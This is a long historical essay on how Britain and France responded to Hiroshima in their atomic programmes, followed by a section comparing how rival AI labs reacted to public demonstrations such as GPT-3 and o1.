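Very few politicians knew of these plans. The historian Peter Hennessy, introducing a collection of Cabinet papers in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, writes that Churchill treated the bomb as a matter for the prime minister alone. In March 1944 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the project, suggested telling the ministers for the army, navy and air force, but Churchill refused. Beside one of Anderson's requests to tell more people, Churchill scrawled "What can they do about it?" (Hymans, 2009, *Britain and Hiroshima*). Britain formally agreed to the bombing of Japan in July 1945, apparently without any discussion in the Cabinet. By then the King's private secretary had for months known more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson.

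Clement Attlee, who had sat in that War Cabinet, became prime minister 11 days before Hiroshima. He knew that the bomb existed, because on 1 August he thanked Truman for a letter about "the new weapon to be used on Japan" (Attlee, 1945). He later said that he had known "absolutely nothing", which Hymans takes to mean nothing about the weapon. But the full quotation in the British Academy volume shows that Attlee was talking about the bomb's effects, and he added that he had known it was bigger and far more explosive than other bombs. The other Labour ministers "had not the remotest idea" that anyone had made an atomic bomb, according to a newspaper report of 8 August reproduced in Papers Past's *Use of New Bomb*.

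If Hiroshima convinced anyone in Britain that an atomic bomb was feasible, it was these ministers. But Anderson could have convinced them quickly with the help of scientists they had good reason to trust. They hadn't known because Churchill kept the project secret from them, and the bombing made that kind of secrecy impossible.

### Attlee's August

On 10 August Attlee set up a committee of ministers, which he called the Atom Bomb Committee and the Cabinet Office called GEN 75. Its first members were Attlee, the foreign secretary Ernest Bevin, Herbert Morrison and Stafford Cripps. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, joined soon after. The committee increased the number of politicians involved from two to about half a dozen, but it did not report to the full Cabinet, and ministers outside it may not have known it existed.

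On 21 August, the day after Stalin signed the edict for his crash programme, Attlee told the House of Commons, in answer to questions, that he had set up an advisory committee. It was to advise on the bomb's international treatment and on British development "whether for industrial or military purposes" (Hansard, 1945). Anderson chaired it, although he now sat with the opposition, and its members included Chadwick and Sir George Thomson, who had chaired the MAUD Committee. The new government was therefore taking advice from men who had been sure for years that the bomb was feasible. Two days later Attlee said that research would continue for the present under the existing Tube Alloys organisation, and that the resources would depend on the programme adopted.

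Attlee set out his thinking for GEN 75 in a memorandum of 28 August. In Oxford University Press's (2015) summary, the idea of war his generation had grown up with was "completely out of date". He expected the countries fighting another major war to use every weapon they had, destroying great cities and killing millions. The only answer seemed to be some form of deterrence, in which fear of retaliation would keep a country from launching an atomic attack. But deterrence might fail, and Attlee was uncomfortable relying on it. He wrote that "only a bold course can save civilisation", and spent much of the autumn pressing Truman for international control of atomic energy.

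The memorandum's argument rests on what a bomb does to a city. Attlee wrote to Truman a month later that his thinking had changed since the United States "demonstrated to the world the terrible effectiveness of the atomic bomb". When he introduced the Atomic Energy Bill in October 1946, he told the Commons that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had demonstrated the military significance of the discovery (Hansard, 1946). For Attlee, Hiroshima settled only one of the three doubts that people had about the bomb before 1945, which was whether it would be a decisive weapon. This increased both the value of having the bomb and the danger of not having it.

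Britain had particular reason to worry because it was small, crowded and within range of bombers from the Continent. An Admiralty study of 2 September forecast that an enemy could build 500 bombs in ten years of peace, and that a tenth of them could put Britain out of action overnight as the main base of the empire. Tizard's committee produced a revised report in July 1946, using studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to The National Archives, the report estimated that 30 to 120 accurately delivered Soviet bombs would make Britain collapse without an invasion, while Britain and the United States would need several hundred to do the same to the Soviet Union. If British leaders believed those figures, they had strong reason to seek international control of atomic weapons and, if that failed, to build a bomb of their own.

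### Harwell and the first reactor

GEN 75 endorsed the scientists' plan for a research establishment in September 1945, and Attlee announced it on 29 October. The establishment would occupy an airfield at Harwell, near Oxford, and cover "all aspects" of atomic energy. He also moved responsibility for the work to the Ministry of Supply, which made munitions. Hansard records that one MP asked whether this meant the government cared more about weapons than about energy, and Attlee replied, "No, not at all." When another told him that really effective research would involve production and cost at least £30 million or £40 million, Attlee said he was very fully advised.

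The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record the British ambassador telling the committee, which oversaw the wartime partnership, about Harwell and its research reactor. He added that London was considering large plants for making bomb material but had not yet decided. On 18 December, GEN 75 approved one reactor to make plutonium, "with the highest urgency and importance", and put off a second because skilled labour and materials were scarce. The reactor and its chemical plant would cost around £20 million and produce enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year.

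The committee decided between plutonium and uranium-235 using knowledge that British scientists had gained in their wartime work, which Britain would have had even if the Americans had not dropped the bomb. Scientists who had stayed in Britain during the war favoured uranium-235, on which they had done much of the early work. Those who had been in America favoured plutonium because it was a more efficient explosive, although they lacked much of the expertise needed to make it. The committee chose plutonium mainly because a reactor would cost less than an enrichment plant of equivalent output.

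### Were the plans already in train?

On one reading, Hiroshima only hastened what officials already intended. Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, a doctoral thesis based on government and parliamentary records, argues that officials and earlier decisions shaped Attlee's policy more than historians had recognised. He finds that within a year officials persuaded the government to move from a public, internationalist policy to the secret pursuit of a bomb in cooperation with the Americans. Harwell fits this reading well, because the scientists had designed and costed it nine months before the bombing, and the officials had approved it.

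The other reading is that Hiroshima turned a scientists' project into a matter for ministers. Hennessy observes that the machinery of Cabinet government became involved with the bomb in the first weeks of Attlee's government. GEN 75 fitted this description only in part, since it kept its business from the rest of the Cabinet. Attlee had also replaced Churchill just before the bombing and, having different habits, might have consulted his colleagues anyway. Still, he created the committee four days after Hiroshima, while a war was ending and his government was new. It is hard to believe that he would have acted so quickly without the bombing.

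Officials had endorsed a plan for an atomic laboratory in April, before Hiroshima, but the bombing helped lead ministers to approve a factory by December. The factory would cost about thirteen times as much as the laboratory, and only ministers could commit that much money. They might eventually have approved it without Hiroshima, since the wartime reasons for leaving the plants to America (more urgent munitions work and German bombers) had gone. But they would first have had to learn that the bomb existed and decide that it mattered, both of which happened because of the bombing.

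Parliament also took an interest in atomic energy after Hiroshima. Roitto counts 150 occasions in 1945 and 1946 when Parliament referred to the subject, and uses them to dispute the claim by Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, that Parliament had neither interest nor influence. The count shows that MPs were interested, but exchanges like the one about Harwell, in which Attlee revealed almost nothing, are weaker evidence that they had influence.

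No party leader seems to have thought the country could do without a bomb. In November 1945 Churchill, now leader of the opposition, told the Commons he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay by the British government's historians, points out that nobody contradicted him. Inside the government the chief dissenter was the physicist Patrick Blackett, a member of Anderson's advisory committee. He sent GEN 75 a paper arguing forcefully against a British bomb, and the Foreign Office called it "dangerous and misleading rubbish". The officials objected to his view of the Soviet Union as peaceful and the United States as the likelier aggressor, and neither side was arguing about physics.

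### Losing the Americans

British ministers had at first expected to build their plants with American help. The promise was in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a memorandum in which the two leaders agreed to continue "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, unless both sides agreed to end it. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when the British raised the memorandum that June, the Americans could not find their copy. It turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought Tube Alloys had to do with naval guns.

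In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister agreed in Washington on full and effective cooperation, but the Americans soon interpreted this as covering only basic science. Truman told Attlee in April 1946 that he did not consider himself obliged to help Britain build a plant. Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons* quotes his message, in which he said he would not want people to say that the two countries had called for international control one day and agreed the next morning to give Britain the means to build "another atomic energy plant". Attlee replied in June with a long account of what British scientists had contributed.

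On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which banned the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. The arrest in February of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, had helped harden opinion in Congress. Some of the British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written a few days earlier.

The McMahon Act cut Britain off from American design information, which made a British bomb more expensive and, on cost alone, should have discouraged it. It also made one more valuable, because ministers could no longer assume that the Americans would treat the weapon as a joint possession. The second effect was evidently stronger. The Act cannot have started the programme, however, because GEN 75 had approved the reactor more than seven months earlier. The chiefs of staff had also recommended in July that Britain acquire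 atomic weapons, and a Cabinet committee had accepted their advice ten days before Truman signed the Act. In 1945 the British had described Harwell to the Americans as a way to play their part in "any common plan", but there was no common plan after August 1946, and Britain went ahead with its own.

### "Whatever it costs"

By then Lord Portal, who was in charge of production, had lost faith in the reactor. Portal, the wartime head of the air force, had taken over the programme in March 1946 and soon heard that radiation damage had almost shut down the American reactors at Hanford. When he visited the United States in May, Groves advised him not to build one. The bombing of Nagasaki with Hanford's plutonium had not removed this doubt about feasibility, because one successful bomb could not show how long a reactor would last. The doubt made a gaseous diffusion plant to enrich uranium more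 attractive, at a further cost of £30 million to £40 million.

GEN 75 considered the plant on 25 October 1946. Michael Perrin, one of Portal's deputies, remembered that the ministers were about to reject it as too expensive when Bevin arrived late. Bevin said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at by an American secretary of state as he had just been by James Byrnes. He said Britain had to have the thing, whatever it cost, and "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The committee approved the plant.

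Perrin told this story on television in 1982, 36 years after the meeting, and the British Academy volume notes that Bevin's words appear nowhere in the minutes. Cabinet minutes of the period were terse, so this isn't a strong reason to doubt him, but historians have perhaps relied on the remark too heavily. Michael Quinlan, a former defence official, commented in a British Academy discussion of the papers that he found almost no trace in them of the view that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else. He found more about a seat at the top table and influence with the United States. Bevin's complaint about Byrnes fits this description quite well, because Bevin wanted status as a way to make the Americans listen to him.

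The plant he rescued contributed nothing to the first British bomb. It did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1954, and the bomb's plutonium came from the reactor route that Portal had doubted.

### January 1947

Britain was building a plutonium factory and planning an enrichment plant, and its air force had formally asked for a bomb, but ministers had not yet decided to make one. Portal asked for a decision at the end of 1946, and on 8 January 1947 Attlee took the question to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once. Attlee, Bevin and Morrison attended with the ministers for supply, defence and the Commonwealth countries. Dalton and Cripps, the economic ministers on GEN 75, were not there, and *What's the Context?* says their absence was no coincidence. The country was close to bankruptcy, and within weeks factories were stopping for lack of coal.

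Bevin told the meeting that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Attlee said in 1961 that, with no NATO yet, the United States might have withdrawn into isolation again, and he could not take risks with British security in the meantime. That fear made sense in 1947, though his explanation fourteen years later may have been tidier than the thinking at the time. A British bomb addressed both Bevin's concern about too much American power and Attlee's about too little American protection.

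Gowing concluded in *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history, that the decision to build a British bomb had "emerged" from general assumptions rather than in response to an immediate military threat. She described a feeling, "almost instinctive", that a great power must have every major new weapon and that Britain must be able to deter an enemy armed with atomic bombs. The chiefs of staff's forecasts support her. In December 1945 they expected that the Soviet Union would not be able to make 50 bombs a year until 1953. But ministers knew that a British bomb would take about five years, so even a distant threat was a reason to begin.

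The same forecasts show that feasibility was no longer in question. The chiefs counted 17 nations with the potential to develop atomic weapons, mainly because those countries had the raw material nearby or in their colonies. Five years earlier, few people would have thought that access to ore was the main obstacle to building a bomb.

### What Britain paid

Attlee told the Commons in November 1945 what Harwell would cost. According to Hansard, he said that other developments were likely to require substantial spending, but that he could give no estimate. His government continued to say very little. In May 1948 it disclosed the decision to build a bomb through a vague answer to a question it had arranged with one of its own MPs.

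| Date | Item | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| November 1944 | Scientists' plan for a research establishment | about £1.5 million |
| November 1945 | Attlee's estimate for Harwell | about £1 million to build, £500,000 a year to run |
| December 1945 | Reactor and plutonium plant | about £20 million |
| October 1946 | Gaseous diffusion plant | £30–40 million |
| By late 1951 | Budget concealed from Parliament | about £100 million |

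When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee had hidden £100 million from Parliament. Archive references in the British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* show him corresponding with his officials about the financing that December. At the wartime exchange rate of about four dollars to the pound, the sum was roughly a fifth of what the Manhattan Project had cost. The comparison is rough because prices had risen and Britain had devalued the pound in 1949, but it suggests how much a country could save by building a bomb after another country had, especially with staff who had worked on the first one.

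Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, inside a frigate moored off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia. This was more than seven years after Hiroshima and three years after the first Soviet test. The chiefs of staff had thought that Britain and Canada could be making 60 bombs a year by 1950. Britain had begun with far better information than the Soviet Union, and had obtained it legitimately, but it never ran a crash programme on the Soviet scale. The staff were on civil service pay, and Christopher Hinton, the engineer who built the factories, worked for much less than his old chemical company had offered him. The Air Ministry refused to give up the airfield at Harwell until Attlee intervened.

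## Why did France answer with reactors and not a bomb?

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, Charles de Gaulle, the head of France's provisional government, had known about the American atomic bomb project for a year because French scientists had told him. Ten weeks after the bombing, his government approved a new agency for atomic energy. It did not tell the agency to make a bomb, and French leaders made no decision about one until the end of 1954.

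### What de Gaulle already knew

Joliot-Curie's team at the Collège de France in Paris had thought about weapons before the war began. In May 1939 they filed three secret patents. One, for "improvements to explosive charges", covered the use of nuclear explosions in mining, public works and war. France's atomic energy agency, the CEA (2025), says in its history that this patent foresaw an atomic weapon but that the team was far from designing one. Francis Perrin, who did the team's calculations, still estimated the critical mass in tons.

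Raoul Dautry, the minister of armaments, backed the work from autumn 1939. The team obtained 8 tons of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo, and in March 1940 a banker working for French intelligence brought back Norway's entire stock of 185 kilograms of heavy water, which the Germans also wanted. When France collapsed in June, Joliot-Curie's colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski took the heavy water to England. The uranium went to Morocco, where it stayed in a disused mine for the rest of the war. Joliot-Curie stayed in Paris and joined the Resistance and the Communist Party.

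Halban, Kowarski and three other scientists from France worked on the British side of the Allied project, in Cambridge and later in Canada. They learned about heavy-water reactors and how to extract plutonium, but not how to build the bomb. One of them, the chemist Jules Guéron, met de Gaulle in Ottawa in July 1944 and told him how far the Americans had got, according to the historian Dominique Mongin in L'Histoire's *Résistance et Dissuasion*.

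De Gaulle heard more about atomic energy after the liberation of Paris. According to *Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the first French atomic reactor* (Radvanyi, 2009), he talked to Joliot-Curie in November 1944 and again in May 1945, when the physicist Pierre Auger, back from Canada, joined them. Dautry, by then minister of reconstruction, urged de Gaulle in March 1945 to restart the research. These conversations produced the idea of a special organisation for atomic energy, which had not yet been created.

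### Ten weeks in the autumn of 1945

The bombing shook de Gaulle even though he had known about the bomb. Hecht (2019) writes in *Political Designs* that Dautry and Joliot-Curie then easily convinced him that a nuclear programme would raise France's standing and speed up its recovery. Jean Toutée, a member of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, drafted the text that founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). De Gaulle received it on 14 October 1945 and asked the Conseil d'État two days later to hurry. According to CEA's *Pionniers d'hier, précurseurs de demain*, the government approved the text on 18 October. The signed ordinance is dated 30 October, so histories give both dates.

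Coutrot (1981), in *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique*, attributes this speed to a handful of scientists and officials who worked in strict secrecy, without interference from parliament or pressure groups. They wrote the agency's rules and then ran the agency.

The *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945), which created the CEA, left the agency's purpose open. Under Article 1, the CEA had to research the uses of atomic energy in science, industry and national defence. It also had to find uranium, build industrial-scale power generators, and study how to protect people from atomic energy's destructive effects. The agency's history takes the mention of defence as a sign that the government was already clearly considering military uses. Bercegol, in *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, argues that the ordinance settled neither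 the purpose of the research nor whether it was civil or military. His reading is closer to the text, which requires generators and never mentions a weapon. Attlee had used similar wording in the Commons in August, before he had decided anything.

The CEA answered to the head of the government, who chaired its committee, and not to any ministry. It kept its accounts as a business would, under rules modelled on those for the newly nationalised Renault works, and was exempt from the usual financial inspections. Stalin's atomic directorate had similar freedom, but it could take whatever it needed from the economy, while the CEA had only a modest grant. Its first grant was 500 million francs, about 10 million dollars at the official exchange rate, or half of one per cent of the sum Truman had announced. In December the franc lost more than half its value against the dollar.

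The agency had two heads. On 3 January 1946 de Gaulle made Joliot-Curie high commissioner, in charge of the science, and Dautry administrator general, in charge of administration and money. The drafters explained that scientists needed to be free of administrative worries, and that the state wanted to control how they spent its funds. The arrangement also paired a Communist with a trusted public servant, which suited a government that included both Communists and Gaullists.

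De Gaulle probably wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Coutrot thinks he meant to win back France's rank by possessing one, and the strategist Bruno Tertrais told L'Histoire he had no doubt that de Gaulle had the possibility in mind. De Gaulle told a press conference in April 1954 that he had created the CEA in 1945 so that France could become an atomic power. By then he was campaigning against a European defence treaty that would have restricted French nuclear work, so he had a reason to make his earlier intentions sound firmer than they were. In any case, he resigned 17 days after appointing the CEA's two heads, and the governments that followed inherited an agency that had no order to build a weapon.

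### Why there was no crash programme

Hiroshima had removed any doubt that a bomb was possible, but France could hardly afford to build one. Hecht reports that the Germans had left more than half of the railway network unusable and had requisitioned most of the machine tools less than 25 years old. Power cuts were constant and coal was short. In the Nuclear Museum's *Postwar France*, the historian Spencer Weart describes people "literally freezing in the dark". The reactor and chemical plant that British ministers approved in December 1945 would have cost about eight times the CEA's initial grant, even at the exchange rate before the franc fell.

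France had no way to obtain the uranium-235 for a bomb. Nobody would sell it enriched uranium, and according to the Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020), the French still considered an enrichment plant out of their reach in the 1950s, when the bomb programme was taking shape. Making plutonium required a great deal of natural uranium. The French had the few tons of oxide hidden in Morocco, while Kurchatov was gathering 45 tons of uranium for his experimental graphite reactor alone. Joliot-Curie began a systematic search for ore in France as soon as he took office, but prospectors did not find the first deposit of pitchblende, a rich uranium ore, until 1948. Bercegol mentions the uranium of France's African colonies and Madagascar, which gave reason for hope but was still in the ground and could not fuel a reactor in 1946.

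American and British secrecy slowed France's nuclear work. The scientists who returned from Canada knew a good deal about reactors and some plutonium chemistry, but France was not an official member of the wartime partnership and had nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. The French had to do their own research on the industrial processes.

Joliot-Curie's opposition to nuclear weapons is a weaker explanation. The day after Nagasaki, he argued in the Communist newspaper *L'Humanité* that atomic energy would be of "inestimable service to mankind in peacetime", according to the Nuclear Museum. He had influence, and a government that wanted a bomb would have had to work around him or replace him. But no government asked him for one. In 1950 he declared that he would not build a bomb, and the government dismissed him that April. Ministers then took more than four years to decide to pursue a weapon,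 which suggests that he had not been the main obstacle.

France also had a positive reason to choose reactors. It had too little coal and no oil, so it had more use for a power station than for a weapon, and for the first few years both required the same work. *Le « moment vulgarisateur français »* (Belot, 2020) describes an extraordinary enthusiasm for atomic energy in France after the bombing. Crowds for Joliot-Curie's first public lecture on it blocked the streets around the Sorbonne, and one physicist predicted that architects would heat houses with pieces of uranium set into the walls. Many people in France took Hiroshima as proof that the atom could replace coal, though the evidence for this was the American reactors, which Stimson and Smyth had described in August and which the scientists in Canada already knew about.

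### ZOE

Joliot-Curie and Kowarski built the first French reactor, a small one, in an old fort at Châtillon, outside Paris. They named it ZOE, for zero power, uranium oxide and heavy water. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite, so a reactor that uses it can run on less uranium. This suited France, which had been collecting heavy water since 1940 and had very little uranium ore.

Nearly all the resources Radvanyi lists for the builders either dated from before Hiroshima or came from the scientists' own experience. The builders had the Paris team's results of 1939–40, the uranium from Morocco, an agreement with Norway for heavy water, and the knowledge that Kowarski, Goldschmidt, Guéron and Auger had brought back from Canada. They also had the reactor sections of the Smyth Report. Kowarski's experience was probably the most valuable, because he had worked on ZEEP, a very similar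 Canadian reactor that started up in September 1945. The French programme thus got design information from its own staff, who had learned it legitimately on an Allied project.

ZOE, France's first reactor, started at 12:12 on 15 December 1948. Delime (2022), in *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, counts France as officially the fourth country with a reactor, after the United States, Canada and Britain. The Soviet Union had started a reactor two years earlier but kept it secret. ZOE produced almost no power. It supplied radioactive isotopes for biology and trained technicians, and in 1949 chemists extracted a milligram of plutonium from its fuel, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes.

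### Plutonium first, a decision later

Dautry died in August 1951, a year after Joliot-Curie's dismissal, and the CEA passed to people with different ambitions. Perrin became high commissioner, and Pierre Guillaumat, an engineer and old ally of de Gaulle, became administrator general. Their political patron was Félix Gaillard, a young junior minister who wanted a plan big enough to impress parliament. According to Hecht, Gaillard argued that 20 billion francs for atomic energy on an industrial scale would be easier to justify than 3 billion for basic research.

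The CEA's committee met in the autumn of 1951 to choose a reactor. Natural uranium was an easy choice of fuel, since France had found some and could not enrich it. For the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, the committee chose graphite, which French firms already made, over heavy water, which would need an expensive new plant and a lot of electricity. An engineer who worked on the early designs told Hecht that many of the people with heavy-water experience were Communists, and that changing technology was also a convenient way to keep them off reactors whose plutonium might be used in a bomb.

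The committee set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years, officially as fuel for future reactors. Hecht finds that almost every member also had the plutonium's military potential in mind, although no head of government had yet seriously considered a bomb. Parliament approved the plan in July 1952 with little debate and voted 38 billion francs, a little over 100 million dollars. (Hecht gives 37.7 million francs, which must be a slip for 37.7 billion.) Communist deputies proposed an amendment to ban French nuclear weapons, but lost the vote heavily.

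The CEA's history maintains that the planners were also thinking of the country's electricity supply, which was true of the next two reactors but hardly of the first, G1. Hecht shows that nobody mentioned generating electricity from G1 until its design was almost finished, when a committee member from the national electricity company suggested adding a small power plant. The CEA agreed, provided that the plant did not interfere with plutonium production. So by 1952 France was no longer really choosing reactors instead of a bomb. Its engineers were building the reactors that a bomb would need, although its diplomats were still telling the United Nations that France would never make one.

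### From Dien Bien Phu to the Sahara

Mongin (1991), in *La genèse de l'armement nucléaire français*, dates the political decision to 1954. That March, General Paul Ely, the chief of staff, told his minister that nuclear weapons had become a test of whether a country was a great power. In May the French army lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. In August the National Assembly rejected the European defence treaty, which would have limited France to 500 grams of plutonium a year.

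Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France created a secret committee on nuclear explosives in November 1954. On 26 December he met ministers and senior officials and concluded that France should start programmes for nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. Three days later the government set up a bureau inside the CEA to design the bomb, and gave it a deliberately bland name, the Bureau d'études générales. His government fell in February 1955, before the cabinet had formally approved anything.

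In May 1955 the next government nevertheless secretly adopted a 100-billion-franc plan for military applications, more than twice the size of the 1952 plan. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, was against a French bomb at first, but his defence minister persuaded him during the year. That autumn France and Britain invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, but withdrew under American pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat. On 30 November the defence ministry and the CEA agreed that the CEA would build a prototype weapon once the government gave the order.

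The historian Frédéric Fogacci called the policy of these years a "non-choice" at a colloquium (CEA, 2026). The governments of the Fourth Republic wanted a bomb, European integration, the Atlantic alliance and French Algeria, but never ranked these goals. Fogacci repeated a story that early in 1958 Perrin asked Gaillard, by then prime minister, what to do with the bomb. Perrin warned that in a few months the scientists would deliver it to Gaillard's courtyard in a wheelbarrow. The story may be embellished, but the administrators and engineers had certainly given the programme more continuity than the ministers had.

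On 11 April 1958 Gaillard ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready to test a bomb from the first quarter of 1960. De Gaulle returned to power in June and confirmed the order in July. The first one, a plutonium implosion device, exploded at Reggane in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960.

### How much did Hiroshima move?

Both the wartime contacts and the bombing contributed to the founding of the CEA. De Gaulle, Dautry and Joliot-Curie had been discussing atomic research for months, and fission was so important that France would surely have resumed work on it anyway. But they had no plan as definite as the British one for Harwell, which had been costed and officially approved. Hiroshima explains the hurry in October, and probably why an impoverished government accepted an agency with such unusual freedom. It may also have reassured ministers who had never heard of Guéron that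 the scientists' ideas were realistic.

Hiroshima's proof of feasibility explains the French bomb much less well than the reactors. Everybody in France had known since August 1945 that a bomb was feasible, so that knowledge cannot account for a change of policy in 1954. But by then the reactors of the 1952 plan were under construction, which lowered the remaining cost of a bomb, and a series of humiliations had made the bomb look more valuable. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, concludes that competition among allies mattered more than the threat from an enemy. This is an unusual stakes effect, because the bombs that troubled French leaders most belonged to their allies. Britain had tested one in 1952, and West Germany was about to rearm.

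Sweden also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible, but it never built one. Within weeks of the bombing, its supreme commander asked the new defence research institute what was known about the bomb, and the institute soon began its own research. Sweden was in some ways better placed than France, since it was neutral, its industry was undamaged and its shale contained large amounts of low-grade uranium. It too chose reactors that ran on natural uranium and could have supplied plutonium for weapons. But it had no great-power status to regain and no nuclear-armed allies to keep up with, and when Swedes debated the bomb openly in the 1950s, the governing Social Democrats were divided. The government put off the decision and limited the institute, at least officially, to research on protection against nuclear attack. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up the option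 of building a bomb.

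## What did rival laboratories do after public AI demonstrations?

AI companies have several times shown the public that something works while withholding part of the method. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a very large language model, in May 2020, and in September 2024 it announced o1, a model that works through problems step by step. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at its rival Anthropic used AI to solve two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Rivals responded within months or even days, whereas governments after 1945 took years. But AI companies do not open their archives, so the evidence of what their managers believed is mostly dates, published papers and the recollections of a few researchers.

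### GPT-3 and the value of scale

A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. By 2020 researchers had seen such models improve as they grew, but many doubted that a much larger one would be worth the millions of dollars needed to train it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Its results persuaded many people that scale alone could produce impressive abilities.

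OpenAI kept the trained model and its training software to itself, and let outsiders use the model only through an online service. But the paper described the model's architecture and much of the method, so this proof of feasibility came with far more design information than the news of Hiroshima did. Toby Shevlane, who studied the release, reported that OpenAI had assumed the model would be hard for bad actors to recreate, and that the paper contained no truly novel insights. Some researchers who worried about the risks of AI thought the paper was the dangerous part of the release, because it showed everyone that larger models trained with more computing power performed better.

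Ben Cottier investigated what rivals did next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022. He examined nine models, including GPT-3 itself, and compiled a database of when their developers had trained them, at what cost and with how many people. He estimated figures the developers had not published, usually with a 90 per cent interval, and questioned people who had worked on the models. He classed seven of the nine as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they learned to predict text, used all their parameters at once and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He defined "replication" narrowly, as a model with the same architecture, trained from scratch, that scored within 2 per cent of the original.

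By that definition, the first team that set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded was at Meta, which published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Meta trained the model in a 78-day project and published the paper about four months later. So for well over a year before that, one of the richest companies in the world either did not want its own GPT-3 or was not ready to start. Waiting saved Meta a lot of money. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B cost about $6 million in computing, including experiments and failed attempts, against $49 million for GPT-3, largely because newer chips were several times more efficient. Meta also needed a core team of only 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

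DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, trained a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, in November and December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. It did not publish Gopher until a year later, so anyone judging by publications would have thought DeepMind was much further behind than it was.

Cottier thought publicity about GPT-3's capabilities had sped up the followers most, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. By publicity he meant attention combined with the belief that a result was promising and worth pursuing. It surged when people began posting examples of what they had done with OpenAI's online service, not when the paper came out. The paper already contained the evidence, but seeing the model work was evidently more persuasive than reading its test scores. Soviet leaders had similarly read about the American bomb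 for years before they saw its effect on Hiroshima.

The main obstacle was a shortage of computing power, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train very large models. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, was convinced early on and wanted to replicate GPT-3, but even with free use of a cloud company's machines it built a model only about a ninth of the size. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, first told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, then lowered his confidence to 40 or 50 per cent. EleutherAI was in much the same position as France in 1945, which knew that a bomb was possible but could not pay for one.

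DeepMind and Google's own AI laboratories had the chips, data and engineers, but in Cottier's judgement they had not realised how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictable the gains from scaling were. This is almost a textbook case of the feasibility effect, in which a well-funded sceptic sees somebody else's experiment succeed.

Cottier is much less certain about the size of the effect. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge before publication, the paper itself or the excitement afterwards. His estimate also does not separate greater confidence from the stakes effect, since Google may have become keener to have a large model simply because OpenAI had one.

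The accounts he collected are also mixed. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that the people behind Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably led others to scale up about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Both accounts can be true if DeepMind's researchers were convinced before their managers were. The researchers could start without GPT-3, but they needed someone else to give them enough chips.

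Cottier also estimated when people would have expected a model of this size. The average trend in computing power pointed to June 2022. Adjusting for the biggest projects' usual lead over the average gave July 2020, and the researcher's remark about a year suggested May 2021. He weighted these dates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which put the expected arrival 11 months after the actual one. The 11-month figure is very rough, because the three dates range from two months to more than two years after the model's actual arrival, but all of them imply that OpenAI was early. Cottier attributes this mainly to OpenAI's willingness to spend more on a single model than its rivals would, particularly Google.

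### What o1 showed and what it hid

GPT-3 and its immediate successors began answering a question straight away. OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, first wrote out a long chain of reasoning in which it could check its work and try another approach. Before then, researchers had published papers on how one might train a model to do this, and rumours that OpenAI was trying had circulated for most of a year, but outsiders did not know whether the method worked well enough to matter.

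Anyone with a subscription could try the preview of OpenAI's o1, and the company published charts showing that the model's scores rose as it spent more computing power on each answer. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, and it showed the model's raw reasoning only in a few sample transcripts. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, complained in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that researchers got "potentially misleading blog posts", whereas earlier advances had come with a proper paper. Some researchers guessed that o1 ran an explicit search through many possible lines of reasoning, which turned out to be a poor guess.

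DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek's model displayed its reasoning in full. It appeared to be stronger than o1-preview at mathematics, about equal at programming and weaker elsewhere. One user found the two equally good at school competition mathematics, and thought DeepSeek's model understood a short story less well than the original GPT-4 had.

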